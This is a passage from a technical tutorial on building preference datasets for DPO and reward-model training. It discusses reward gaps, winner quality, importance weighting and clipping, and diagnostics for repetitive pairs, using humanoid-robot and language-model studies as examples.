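Suppose the student has α = 0.8 and answers correctly about 80% of the time, while the teachers have α = 0.5 and 0.3 and are right 67% and 60% of the time. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, the right side is typically around 0.02 because errors in random directions barely overlap, so the student can learn from two teachers that are both worse than it is. In ten dimensions, the right side would typically be around 0.2, and training on their pairs could easily make the student worse.

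Training for too long is also a problem, because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors. The proof also assumes that the questions vary in every direction. If every question were nearly the same, the student could only learn which teacher was right about that one question. The theorem shows how much a student can learn from a consistent gap across many contexts. A set of 100 humanoid pairs that all compare a run with a fall is a very different situation.

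### Whether the winner matters more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that large gaps work mainly because they tend to come with better winners. They show that if winners and losers are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

policy ∝ reference policy × (frequency among winners / frequency among losers)^(1/β).

Suppose sprints make up 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers, while jogs make up 40% of the winners and 80% of the losers. The winner-to-loser ratios are 3 for sprinting and 0.5 for jogging. If the reference policy does both equally often and β is 1, the trained policy sprints six times as often as it jogs. If falls then replace half of the losers, leaving 10% sprints and 40% jogs, the ratios become 6 and 1. Even with these much worse losers, the policy still sprints six times as often as it jogs.

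If the rejected trajectory in every pair is a fall, as in the Humanoid pairs, the formula divides by zero for both sprinting and jogging, so it can't rank them.

Pan and colleagues also state, too strongly, that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. Probabilities have to add up to one, so changing the probability of other responses can change that of a missing one. The earlier example showed how training can shift probability to standing still even when no pair includes it. It is safer to conclude that DPO gets no direct signal to make a missing response more likely, however good that response is.

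They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that Geng et al. and Melikidze et al. used. Scoring the responses with a reward model let them vary the quality of the preferred response and the size of the reward gap separately. The last column is the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark.

| Winner's average score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
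| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Pairs with better winning trajectories always gave better policies. Better winners added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the reward gap stayed about the same, while widening the gap with the winners fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The differences were smaller on other benchmarks, so the result applies mostly to chat.

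Pan and colleagues also considered pairing fixed, high-quality winners with losers drawn from the current policy. When β is small, training on these pairs is nearly the same as imitating the winners, because the pushes away from the policy's own samples cancel out on average. The experiment supported this, with imitation raising the chat win rate from 12.7% to 35.8% and preference training raising it to 37.6%.

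Geng and colleagues found that imitation hurt when the responses came from weaker models. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results, because the winners in their main experiments included responses much better than the model could already write. Copying such responses provides most of the benefit when they are available, but otherwise the policy has to learn from the contrast between winners and losers.

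Winner quality can't explain everything, however. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the winners chosen by DTS and MaxMinLCB had higher average scores than those chosen by DRTS and DeltaUCB, yet DTS and MaxMinLCB improved the policy by about 2 points instead of 12. Their losers were nearly as good as their winners, so DPO had little to learn from. Pan and colleagues accept that some contrast is necessary, and the smallest average gap they tested may already have been large enough. Most likely, DPO learns little when the gap is very small, but once there is a clear difference, better winners help more than worse losers.

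### One pair per prompt, or the top of the pool

None of this fully explains the Humanoid result, because choosing the largest gaps should have selected good winners there too. One plausible reason is that the Humanoid rule ranked the whole pool, which doesn't guarantee that the chosen pairs cover varied contexts. ActiveUltraFeedback picks one pair for each prompt, so 60,000 pairs cover 60,000 contexts. The largest gap may come from a wrong calculation for a maths question, and from an unhelpful answer for a request for advice. This explanation is an inference, since none of these experiments compared the two approaches directly.

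The second approach quickly becomes repetitive. Suppose a pool contains 200 segments with evenly spaced rewards. The 100 pairs with the largest gaps all come from the 14 best and 14 worst segments, so the team would use at most 28 of the 200. A random sample of 100 pairs would use about 127. If the team instead took one pair from each of 100 start states, it would use 200 different trajectories.

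The problem is worse when one kind of failure dominates. In a set of 200 segments with the same mixture as the earlier humanoid pool, 120 are falls and only two are sprints, which gives 240 possible sprint-fall pairs. If sprints earn the most reward and falls the least, a budget of 100 labels would go entirely to comparing those two sprints with falls.

Some evidence for this explanation comes from a different problem, choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects questions with answers for models that process images and text. Despite its name, it doesn't choose preference pairs for training the final model. It trains the model for one step on a batch of examples and measures how much the loss on each falls. A small network learns to predict which examples produce the largest drops, then scores every example in the pool.

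The full method adds an outside quality rating and a diversity score to this prediction. The diversity score is one minus the similarity between an example's input and the closest input already chosen, so a duplicate gets 0 and an unrelated input gets 1. The team used each combination to choose 10% of a dataset of about 186,000 examples. A result of 100 means that training on the selected examples worked as well as training on the full dataset.

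| Selection method | Performance relative to the full dataset |
|---|---|
| Predicted benefit alone | 92.33 |
| Predicted benefit and quality | 93.25 |
| Random | 95.30 |
| Predicted benefit and diversity | 99.26 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
| All three | 102.63 |

Choosing the examples with the highest predicted benefit did worse than choosing at random. Sun and colleagues suggest that this rule mostly picked a narrow group of easy examples. Penalising similar inputs added about 7 points and made predicted benefit useful for selection, while adding the quality rating barely helped. Small differences in the table could be noise, since random selection scored 95.30 with 10% of the data but only 93.82 with 15%. The improvement from diversity is several times larger than that 1.48-point drop.

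The diversity score compares only inputs, so it mainly spreads the selection over more contexts. Choosing one pair per prompt is a simpler way to do this. ActiveDPO, the gradient-based method from the previous section, also penalises repetition, but it compares pairs by how their responses differ.

Varying the contexts isn't always enough. DeltaQwen used the same prompts as the other rules and chose one pair for each, but the responses in every pair came from the same two models. It produced the best policy with DPO but by far the worst reward model, and with IPO and SimPO it did worse than random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues blame the dataset's limited diversity. The reward model may also have learned to recognise the larger model's style, the shortcut described earlier.

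Other differences could also explain why large gaps worked better for language models. The robotics experiment compared selection rules on at most 100 pairs, while the language-model experiments used tens of thousands. A language model can also apply what it learns from one answer to many related ones, and a humanoid policy may be less able to do this.

A robotics team that wants to use reward gaps should generate several runs from each start state and choose a pair from each group, so that the label depends less on a lucky start. If the losing run in most pairs is still a fall, the team should keep a few of those pairs and choose the rest from runs where the robot stays up. It can also limit the size of the gap. When people provide the labels, predicted gaps between 1 and 4 give at least 45% of the maximum information about scale, and they still allow comparisons between a good run and a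 slightly better one.

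## Importance sampling and reweighting

The Humanoid and Pusher project called its selection rule importance sampling. People use that name for at least three practices:

- *Correcting* data from one distribution to learn about another, by giving more weight to cases that the other distribution would produce more often.
- *Oversampling* informative cases on purpose, then giving them less weight to compensate.
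- *Selecting* the highest-scoring pairs and training on them without weights.

Statisticians would use the term "importance sampling" only for correcting and for weighted oversampling, because the weights determine which distribution the results describe. The Humanoid and Pusher project selected pairs instead, as does DUO's priority sampling. Adding weights afterwards couldn't have corrected the Humanoid set, because the selection rule gave every pair outside the top of the ranking no chance of selection.

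### The weight of a trajectory

Suppose a behaviour policy sprints in 10 of 100 runs and jogs in the other 90, and a team wants to estimate the average reward of a policy that does each half the time. A sprint's importance weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a jog's is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. If a sprint earns 10 and a jog earns 6, the weighted average is (10 × 5 × 10 + 90 × 0.556 × 6) / 100 = 8, the correct average for an even mixture.

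For a real humanoid, the team has to build each trajectory's probability from its steps:

p(τ|π) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

The terms starting with p are the chance of the start state and the physics. They don't depend on the policy, so, as in the DPO loss, they cancel when the probability under the wanted policy π is divided by the probability under the behaviour policy π_b:

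w(τ) = the product over all steps of π(a|s) / π_b(a|s).

The team can therefore calculate the weight without a model of the physics, if it saved the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Murphy (2025) adds in *Reinforcement Learning* that a team without those probabilities can estimate them from the recorded actions. The physics terms cancel only if they are the same for both policies, so these weights can't correct for differences between a simulator and a real robot.

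### Why long trajectories cause trouble

Small deviations from a ratio of 1 compound over a trajectory. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.05 at every step gives a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, while a ratio of 0.95 gives about 0.006. A single trajectory can then outweigh thousands of others.

The *effective sample size* measures this problem:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

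The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, it is the number of trajectories. For ten trajectories, one with a weight of 10 and nine with a weight of 1, it is 19² / 109, or about 3.3, so the weighted average is roughly as noisy as an ordinary average of three or four trajectories.

Suppose a behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the target policy chooses the first 60% of the time. The importance ratio is 1.2 for the first action and 0.8 for the second. A typical run under the behaviour policy contains about equal numbers of each action.

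| Steps | Weight of a typical run | Effective share of a large sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | Practically zero |

The weights still average 1 in theory, but at 1,000 steps that average depends on trajectories so rare that no realistic dataset would contain one. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proves, for a simple problem, that the variance grows exponentially with trajectory length. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to reduce variance, doesn't remove the exponential growth. According to *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017), the number of trajectories needed in some problems grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the number of steps.

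The table also shows that longer runs tend to get smaller weights, an effect that *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes in general. This is a drawback for the humanoid task, where successful runs last longer than falls. A fall after 20 steps would typically have a weight of 0.66, and a full run about a billionth, mostly because the full run's weight multiplies the ratios from more steps.

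Preference pairs make the problem worse because a pair's weight is the product of two trajectory weights. If the 100-step trajectories in the table are paired at random, the effective share drops from 2% of trajectories to 0.04% of pairs.

When rewards arrive at every step, a team can reduce the variance by weighting each reward using only the actions taken up to that point. This doesn't work for preferences because a preference label covers the whole segment, but showing labellers shorter segments does reduce the variance.

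### Clipping

The usual remedy is to cap the weights. In the earlier set of ten trajectories, capping the weight of 10 at 3 raises the effective sample size from 3.3 to 8, but it also cuts that trajectory's share of the total weight from 53% to 25%. If that trajectory is the only sprint, sprinting then counts about half as much as it should under the target distribution.

Clipping importance ratios changes which policy the weighted data represent. Suppose the behaviour policy takes two actions equally often and the target policy takes the first 90% of the time, so the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. Capping them at 1 leaves weights of 1 and 0.2, which correspond to a policy that takes the first action 83% of the time. Murphy describes the same effect in V-trace, a reinforcement learning method that clips the ratio at each step and so evaluates a policy between the behaviour policy and the target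 policy.

The bias from capping the weights is often worth accepting, because an unbiased estimate with an effective sample size of three trajectories is of little use. But if the cap affects most of the target policy's typical behaviour, the team probably needs new data.

### Oversampling rare contrasts

Suppose a pool contains 900 pairs that compare running with falling and 100 that compare two ways of running, and a team can label only 200 of them. A random sample would include about 180 of the first kind and 20 of the second, so the team labels 100 of each instead.

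Weighting each pair by the inverse of its chance of selection recovers the pool's proportions. A running-and-falling pair had one chance in nine of being chosen, so its weight is 9, while the others were certain to be chosen and have a weight of 1. Scaled to average 1, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the effective sample size is about 122. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) uses weights this way because selective labelling without a correction may never find the best predictor for the original data, even with unlimited labels.

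Whether to use the weights in training depends on what the reward model is for. Suppose the team has to choose between two reward models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on running against falling | 99% | 95% |
| Accuracy on two ways of running | 60% | 85% |
| Average with correcting weights | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| Average without weights | 79.5% | 90.0% |

Training with the weights favours model A, which is better at predicting the label of a random pair from the pool, while training without them favours model B, which is much better at telling a good run from a mediocre one. Fine-tuning a humanoid that can already run requires model B, so the team should leave the weights out of training but apply them when reporting the model's accuracy on the original pool.

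The correcting weights would return the 100 rare pairs' share of the total loss to a tenth. Oversampling would still help somewhat, because the team would have 100 labels on ways of running instead of 20. But if the team thinks the pool's proportions are wrong for the policy, it has no reason to restore them.

For a chatbot, the pool's proportions may be the ones that matter. If a team oversamples rare medical questions but wants the best answers on average across the questions its users actually ask, it should use the importance weights.

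The choice matters less for a reward model that can fit both kinds of pair perfectly, because it doesn't have to compromise between them. Large neural networks often come close to this on their training data. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), correcting weights helped simple models such as linear regression, but the uncorrected bias could help neural networks generalise. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) also cites earlier doubts about the value of importance weighting in deep learning. Neither tested preference training, but both are reasons to compare weighted and unweighted training before assuming that the statistically correct version is better.

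### Behaviour that nobody sampled

Reweighting cannot make up for missing behaviour, such as hopping, if no trajectory in the dataset shows it. The importance sampling estimate is unbiased only if the behaviour policy gives some probability to everything the target policy does. In practice, that probability must also be high enough for the behaviour to appear in the sample.

The effective sample size doesn't show whether the data is missing a behaviour. Suppose the target policy hops half the time and runs half the time, but the policy that generated the data always runs. If both policies run in the same way, each recorded trajectory has a weight of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is at its maximum, even though the data contains no hopping.

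The average weight is a better warning sign, because it should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here. The average can also be low when trajectories are long, because the sample can miss the rare ones with enormous weights. In either case, the dataset provides little evidence about what the target policy would do. The team should generate some hopping trajectories and have them labelled.

### Correcting DPO and reward models

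Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, used the weights to make a fixed dataset imitate on-policy data. DPO's loss limits divergence from the reference policy properly only while the two policies are close. They therefore multiply each pair's loss by

(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) × (π(loser) / π_ref(loser)),

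and cap the result. (Their printed formula uses a maximum, which would set a floor, but the text describes a cap.) If the reference policy generated the responses and can produce everything the current policy can, the uncapped loss equals the on-policy DPO loss on average.

The method gives less weight to pairs that the policy has become less likely to produce. The weight stays at 1 when training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, but falls to 0.25 when both probabilities halve.

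On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and weak regularisation, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse. The weighted version held steady or kept improving, and it diverged much less from the reference policy. Of the caps tested, about 2.7 gave the best win rate, roughly 92% against the dataset's preferred summaries. On Anthropic-HH, the weighted policy's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

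The gain is real but may not come from imitating on-policy data. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, which suggests that the policy was moving probability to responses outside the dataset. The updates shrank with the weights, an effect the team compares to early stopping. The denominator is also only an approximation on Anthropic-HH, because the responses came from Anthropic's models, not the Llama reference policy. A comparison with DPO at a gradually decreasing learning rate would help separate these explanations.

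Reweighting can also be used to update a reward model without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy is more likely to produce. The method retrains only occasionally, because doing so after every policy update would take too much compute. In an illustrative problem, the policy stopped improving early under ordinary training but kept improving with a corrected reward model.

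Reweighting works only if the old pairs still contain enough of the new behaviour. In the earlier humanoid example, where sprints rose from 1% to 50%, each sprint would have a weight of 50, and the only pair that compared two sprints would have a weight of 2,500. That pair's label, which might be wrong, would largely determine how the reward model ranks sprints.

### Weighting the steps of a video model

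A diffusion model generates an image or video by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Each denoising step counts as an action, so a trajectory can have hundreds of steps. *SDPO* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses one clipped importance ratio at a time instead of multiplying the ratios across those steps.

The simpler method, DPO-C&M, multiplies each step's loss by the ratio of the step's likelihood under the model to its likelihood under the process that added noise to the training video, clipped to a narrow range around 1. SDPO uses the inverse of this ratio, also clipped, and takes the larger of the two values in each pair. This is the opposite of ordinary importance weighting, since a step gets a larger multiplier when it is less likely under the model. SDPO is probably better understood as a way to stabilise training, although the paper presents it as a full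 correction for off-policy data.

It does that well. Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter video model on 10,000 pairs ranked by people, and scored it on VBench, a video-quality benchmark:

| Method | Score after 500 steps | Score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, without weights | 81.16 | 67.28 |
| DPO-C&M | 81.37 | 81.46 |
| SDPO | 81.53 | 81.68 |

The original model scored 80.91, so the improvements are small except where Diffusion-DPO collapses. DPO-C&M also avoids the collapse, so the inverse weights aren't needed to prevent it. Human raters saw a bigger difference. They compared videos from four models and ranked SDPO's first for 67% of 200 prompts.

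The team also tried pairs that always ranked a stronger model's video above one from the model being trained. These pairs had consistently lower ratios than on-policy pairs, and the probabilities of the winning and losing videos fell together. Low weights can therefore help identify pairs that are too unlike the policy's own output to be very useful for training it, though clipping the weights doesn't make those pairs more relevant.

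### Weighting good examples

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, apply importance weights to imitation. Their method needs only successful trajectories, not preference pairs. Suppose a policy pulls two levers equally often, and the left one succeeds half the time while the right one always succeeds. Among the successes, two-thirds are right pulls, so a policy that imitates them pulls right only two-thirds of the time.

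Importance-weighted fine-tuning multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its probability under a recent copy of the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Right pulls now have a weight of 1.33 and left pulls 0.67, and fitting the weighted data raises the share of right pulls to 80%. Another round raises it to 89%, and the share approaches 100% as training continues.

The same feedback can destroy useful variety. If both levers always succeed but the sample happens to contain 52 left pulls and 48 right pulls, the weights amplify the imbalance. After 20 rounds of this reweighting, the policy would pull left 83% of the time. Qin and Springenberg limit this effect by clipping or smoothing the weights.

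With reweighting, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 1,000 worked solutions scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. That is a difference of three problems out of 30. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 60.6% to 64.1%, while the score on a larger mathematics test barely changed. The researchers couldn't get the probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions, so they used the Qwen model's probabilities from before training. As a result, the weights measured how far training had moved the policy rather than how the data differed from it.

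In simulated control tasks, adding the weights usually helped little when the method already sampled better trajectories more often. The main exception was a walking robot trained on varied data, where the weights raised the score from 66 to 76.

### Weighting whole segments

PAWS, a method for robots, avoids long products of probability ratios by calculating its weights from preferences. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, first use the labels to train an advantage function, which estimates how good each action is compared with the policy's usual choice. They add up the advantages over a segment to get A, and weight the segment by

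w = e^(A/λ).

The policy then imitates all the segments in proportion to these weights, so it stays close to the recorded behaviour but favours its better parts. The weights are importance weights for a target distribution that the method defines by reweighting the data, so the target includes only sampled segments.

The parameter λ controls how selective the weights are. Three segments with A = 2, 1 and 0 have an effective sample size of about 2 when λ is 1, and almost 3 when λ is 10. The team chooses an effective sample size, and the method finds the matching λ. They set the effective sample size to 10% of the data for robot-arm tasks and 30% for locomotion.

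With 500 preferences, performance on three arm tasks was best when the effective sample size was 10% of the dataset. With 50, a larger share worked better, probably because 10% would leave only about five effective preferences. A dataset builder also has to check which segments have the large weights, because effective sample size doesn't measure how similar the segments are. Fifty near-identical sprints with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50.

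Taranovic and colleagues compared weighting each whole segment with weighting each action by its own estimated advantage. These are average success rates over ten simulated arm tasks, using two kinds of network for the advantage function:

| Preferences | Segment weights | Single-action weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51–52% | 40–44% |
| 500 | 78% | 63–67% |

A preference label constrains only the total advantage of a segment, so the advantage function can predict every label correctly and still credit the wrong actions within a segment. Those errors don't change the segment's weight, which depends only on the total. When the team kept an advantage function trained on 64-step segments but split the data into shorter pieces for the policy update, success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8.

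The data source probably contributed to this result. The recordings came from four checkpoints of different skill levels, so the actions within a segment tended to be good or bad together. If the team had added independent noise to an expert's actions, many segments would have mixed good actions with bad ones. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-action weights to do better in that case.

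## Checking whether a preference dataset is too homogeneous

Before paying for any labels, a team can check whether its pairs all make the same comparison, because the trajectories and their pairing determine what a model can learn from the labels. The team should start with the checks that take the least work and finish them all before training.

### Contexts and reward gaps

The number of pairs can be misleading, so the first check is to count the distinct contexts, treating near-duplicates as one. For example, in the sonnet-writing task of *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), training on 65 pairs from 65 prompts improved the score by 0.28 points over supervised fine-tuning. Training on 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no improvement and was unstable, since the extra pairs only added slightly different rejected continuations.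 All these differences are tiny, so they are weak evidence.

Merging public datasets may also add fewer contexts than expected. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five preference datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm* and found that two of them, TuluDPO and UltraFeedback, overlapped substantially. But counting contexts can't show what the pairs compare. The 100 pairs of running against falling had 100 different starting poses, but they all made the same comparison.

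The next step is to plot the estimated reward gaps, which requires a known reward function or a separate reward model. DPO's implied reward can't be used before training because it is zero for every response, as *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) notes. A single peak at a large gap suggests that most pairs compare success with failure. A peak near zero could mean that the trajectories are nearly identical, or that they differ in ways whose effects on reward cancel out. Djuhera and colleagues found that the gaps in the HelpSteer dataset clustered near zero, which they attribute to similar responses.

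Pairs can have very different score gaps and still show the same contrast. Under Humanoid's standard scoring, a full run outscores runs that end in a fall after 20, 200 and 800 steps by about 4,900, 4,000 and 1,000 points, but all three pairs compare running with falling.

### Watching a random sample

The team should then watch some randomly chosen pairs and write down the main difference in each. If a particular difference appears in 1% of the pairs in a large dataset, a sample of 100 pairs has a 63% chance of including it, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

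Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 training pairs. They then did the same for responses written before and after training. In the case they examined closely, differences that were common in the training pairs also tended to be common between the old and new responses. Tallying the differences in a sample of pairs can therefore help predict what a policy will learn. However, some of the match may arise because GPT-4o-mini tends to name the same differences whatever it reads.

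People can also miss differences that a policy learns from. Few viewers would have noticed the slightly higher joint speeds that misled the Reacher reward model.

### Counting the contrasts

To measure repetition, subtract one trajectory's features from the other's in every pair and cluster the resulting difference vectors. A vector and its negative should go in the same cluster, because swapping the two trajectories doesn't change the comparison. If p_i is the share of pairs in cluster i, then

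effective number of contrasts = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the clusters. For 100 pairs, this gives:

| Pairs in each cluster | Effective number of contrasts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.2 |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 2.6 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 4.0 |

The result depends heavily on the features used for clustering. Suppose the 97 pairs in the second row all compare running with falling, and the features include detailed joint angles. The clustering might split those pairs equally into forward, backward, left and right falls. The effective number would rise from 1.2 to 4.5, although the dataset would contain no more information about how to run. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation without the pairs that include a failure, which would leave only the other three pairs in this example if they contain no falls.

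DUO avoids this problem by clustering on predicted rewards, but its clusters then don't reflect differences that have no effect on those predictions. The number of clusters also affects the result, so a team should keep it fixed when comparing datasets.

There is no standard threshold for a good score. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal across six widely used language-model datasets. A low score may therefore be normal, and comparing the chosen pairs with random pairs from the same pool is more useful than judging the score alone.

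How often each pair of responses is compared can matter even when the dataset includes every pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy that has only one adjustable parameter. When some pairs were compared more often than others, DPO lowered the starting policy's average reward to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, it raised the reward to 1.17. Large networks are much more flexible, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

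For text, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds the features automatically. The method turns the two responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then describes each difference using, on average, four of 32 learned features. A language model names the features, and none of these steps uses preference labels.

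In a comparison of PRISM with Community Alignment, whose annotators had received the same instructions, PRISM's pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused to answer, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as practical steps versus advice about mindset. A team could have found this difference before collecting any labels.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted labels with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.77 for a full reward model. The method therefore captures much, but not all, of what labellers respond to. Movva and colleagues left out maths and coding questions because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

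### Inspecting the spectrum

The design covariance matrix gives a similar measure without clustering. Its eigenvalues show how much the pairs differ along each of several perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue of zero means no pair differs in that direction.

Suppose 98 pairs have the difference vector (1, 1, 0), one has (1, −1, 0) and one has (0, 0, 1). After scaling each vector to length 1, the eigenvalues are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The exponential of their entropy is 1.1, so the set has little more than one effective direction. Reversing a pair does not change the result.

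Scaling can make two nearly identical strides look very different, so the team should first remove pairs with tiny differences. It should also use far fewer features than pairs, because with 1,000 features and 100 pairs, at least 900 eigenvalues are zero however varied the pairs are. The spectrum also can't reveal a missing contrast in something the features don't measure, such as arm movement.

### Metrics for comparing datasets

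Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, proposed three ways to compare preference datasets: by size, by label noise and by how much the two responses in each pair differ. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets.

More data didn't reliably help on RewardBench, a broad test of reward models. Models trained with 30% of the labels flipped still kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. Shen and colleagues suggest that better datasets tolerate more noise, but a repetitive dataset can too. If 30 of the 100 running-and-falling labels were wrong, the other 70 would still show that running is better.

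Another test compared pairs of dissimilar responses with a random sample of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with at least a billion parameters. None of these tests involved training a policy, so they can't show how well the metrics predict policy quality.

Huang and Goyal did test their metric on policies. DCRM, short for distance-calibrated reward margin, scores a pair by

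(sigmoid(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + difference in log-probability + 1).

The edit distance counts the token changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the log-probabilities come from the reference policy. The metric favours pairs with a clear difference in quality but few other differences. They measured how closely each dataset's average was related to the improvement in a chat win rate:

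| Dataset average | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.43 |
| Edit distance | −0.51 |
| Difference in log-probability | −0.55 |
| DCRM | 0.59 |

Datasets whose paired responses differed more therefore tended to produce worse policies. But DCRM scores the quality of each pair's contrast separately, so 100 copies of one good pair would get the same average as 100 different, equally good pairs.

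*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting what a policy will learn. The method groups features inside a language model and measures which groups are more active in winning responses than in losing ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these differences explained 90% of the variation in how feature groups changed after DPO, but predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data and often had no noticeable effect.

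That is strong evidence that the contrasts in a dataset shape the policy. However, the method requires labels, and the test used prompts from the training dataset. The method also predicts how behaviour will change, but not whether the policy will improve. In this case, the training made the model more willing to comply with unsafe requests.

Djuhera and colleagues used task type, prompt quality and reward-model scores to build a new mixture from their five datasets. It was 30% smaller than TuluDPO but raised the average benchmark score from 54.0 to 56.0 for a Llama model and from 59.6 to 62.1 for a Qwen model. The mixture changed both quality and task balance, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone. The paper gives TuluDPO's share of maths prompts as 17% in one place and 5.3% in another.

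None of these studies tested whether the effective number of contrasts predicts policy quality. The number is a useful warning sign, but a team shouldn't treat it as a score to maximise. A test could follow the approach of *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), which measures how well dataset metrics, including diversity measures, predict results when the starting models and training procedure stay the same. *DataPrep-Bench* does not use preference data.

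### Warning signs during training

If the loss keeps falling while the policy's return stays flat, the policy may be training on a distinction it has already learned. Improvement on only one type of failure is another warning sign. A humanoid might fall less often without running any faster, so the team should track falls, speed and energy use separately.

When Djuhera and colleagues trained the Llama model on a dataset that contained only code, its score on a coding test rose from 57.9 to 70.7, but its score on a science reasoning test fell from 55.0 to 45.1. Its average over 14 benchmarks hardly changed. The Qwen model also improved at coding, but its science score stayed about the same, so narrow data don't always damage other skills.

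Several other problems can produce the same signs:

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | Loss rises on new pairs of the same kind. With a homogeneous dataset, it usually falls. |
| Missing or weak KL penalty | The policy moves far from the reference policy, and a larger β improves the return. |
| Noisy labels | Labellers change their answers when they see the same pair again. |
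| Winners becoming less likely | The policy gives winning trajectories a lower probability than the reference policy does. |
| Different conditions in use | Performance drops when the policy leaves its training setup. |
| Credit for the wrong actions | The reward model ranks segments correctly but scores individual actions badly. |

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) gives examples of two of these problems. Across 16 DPO configurations, the probability of correct responses could fall even when the margin between winners and losers was wide. Separately, one model was trained without a prompt that it received in use, and its average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

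A team can sometimes estimate label noise from data it already has. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores the same person gave on similar prompts, and finds systematic inconsistencies in two datasets. Some of these inconsistencies may be reasonable, because the prompts weren't identical.

Correct labels can also lead to a bad reward model. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a gamble that wins 10% of the time and is worse on average than a safe choice. In three of the four training pairs, the preferred trajectory is a winning gamble. The reward model assigns some of the credit to the decision to gamble, so it scores gambling above the safe choice.

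### An experiment that isolates variety

A team can test whether repetition is the problem by building one dataset that mostly repeats a single contrast and another that balances several. The two datasets should match in number of labels and contexts, average quality of winners and losers, spread of reward gaps, and mixture of behaviour policies. The training settings should also be the same.

For the humanoid, reward gaps are the hardest to match because pairs that compare running with falling usually have much larger gaps than pairs that compare two running styles. The team can sort pairs into bins by gap and winner quality, then give both datasets the same number of pairs from each bin. If a bin contains only one type of contrast, the team has to leave it out or generate more trajectories. Without this matching, the experiment might only show the effect of smaller gaps.

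Pairs can be sorted using reward-model scores. Pan and colleagues found that policies trained on data filtered this way did better than those trained on data filtered by an AI judge. But if the reward model was trained on the same repetitive data, its estimates of the gap within a pair may be wrong for exactly the pairs that matter, so another scorer should check a sample.

The experiment also needs a random selection of the same size from the same pool. Without one, Sun and colleagues would have missed that their benefit-only rule failed. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), a face recognition study, similarly compares removing duplicate images with removing the same number of images at random, which separates the effect of repetition from the effect of dataset size.

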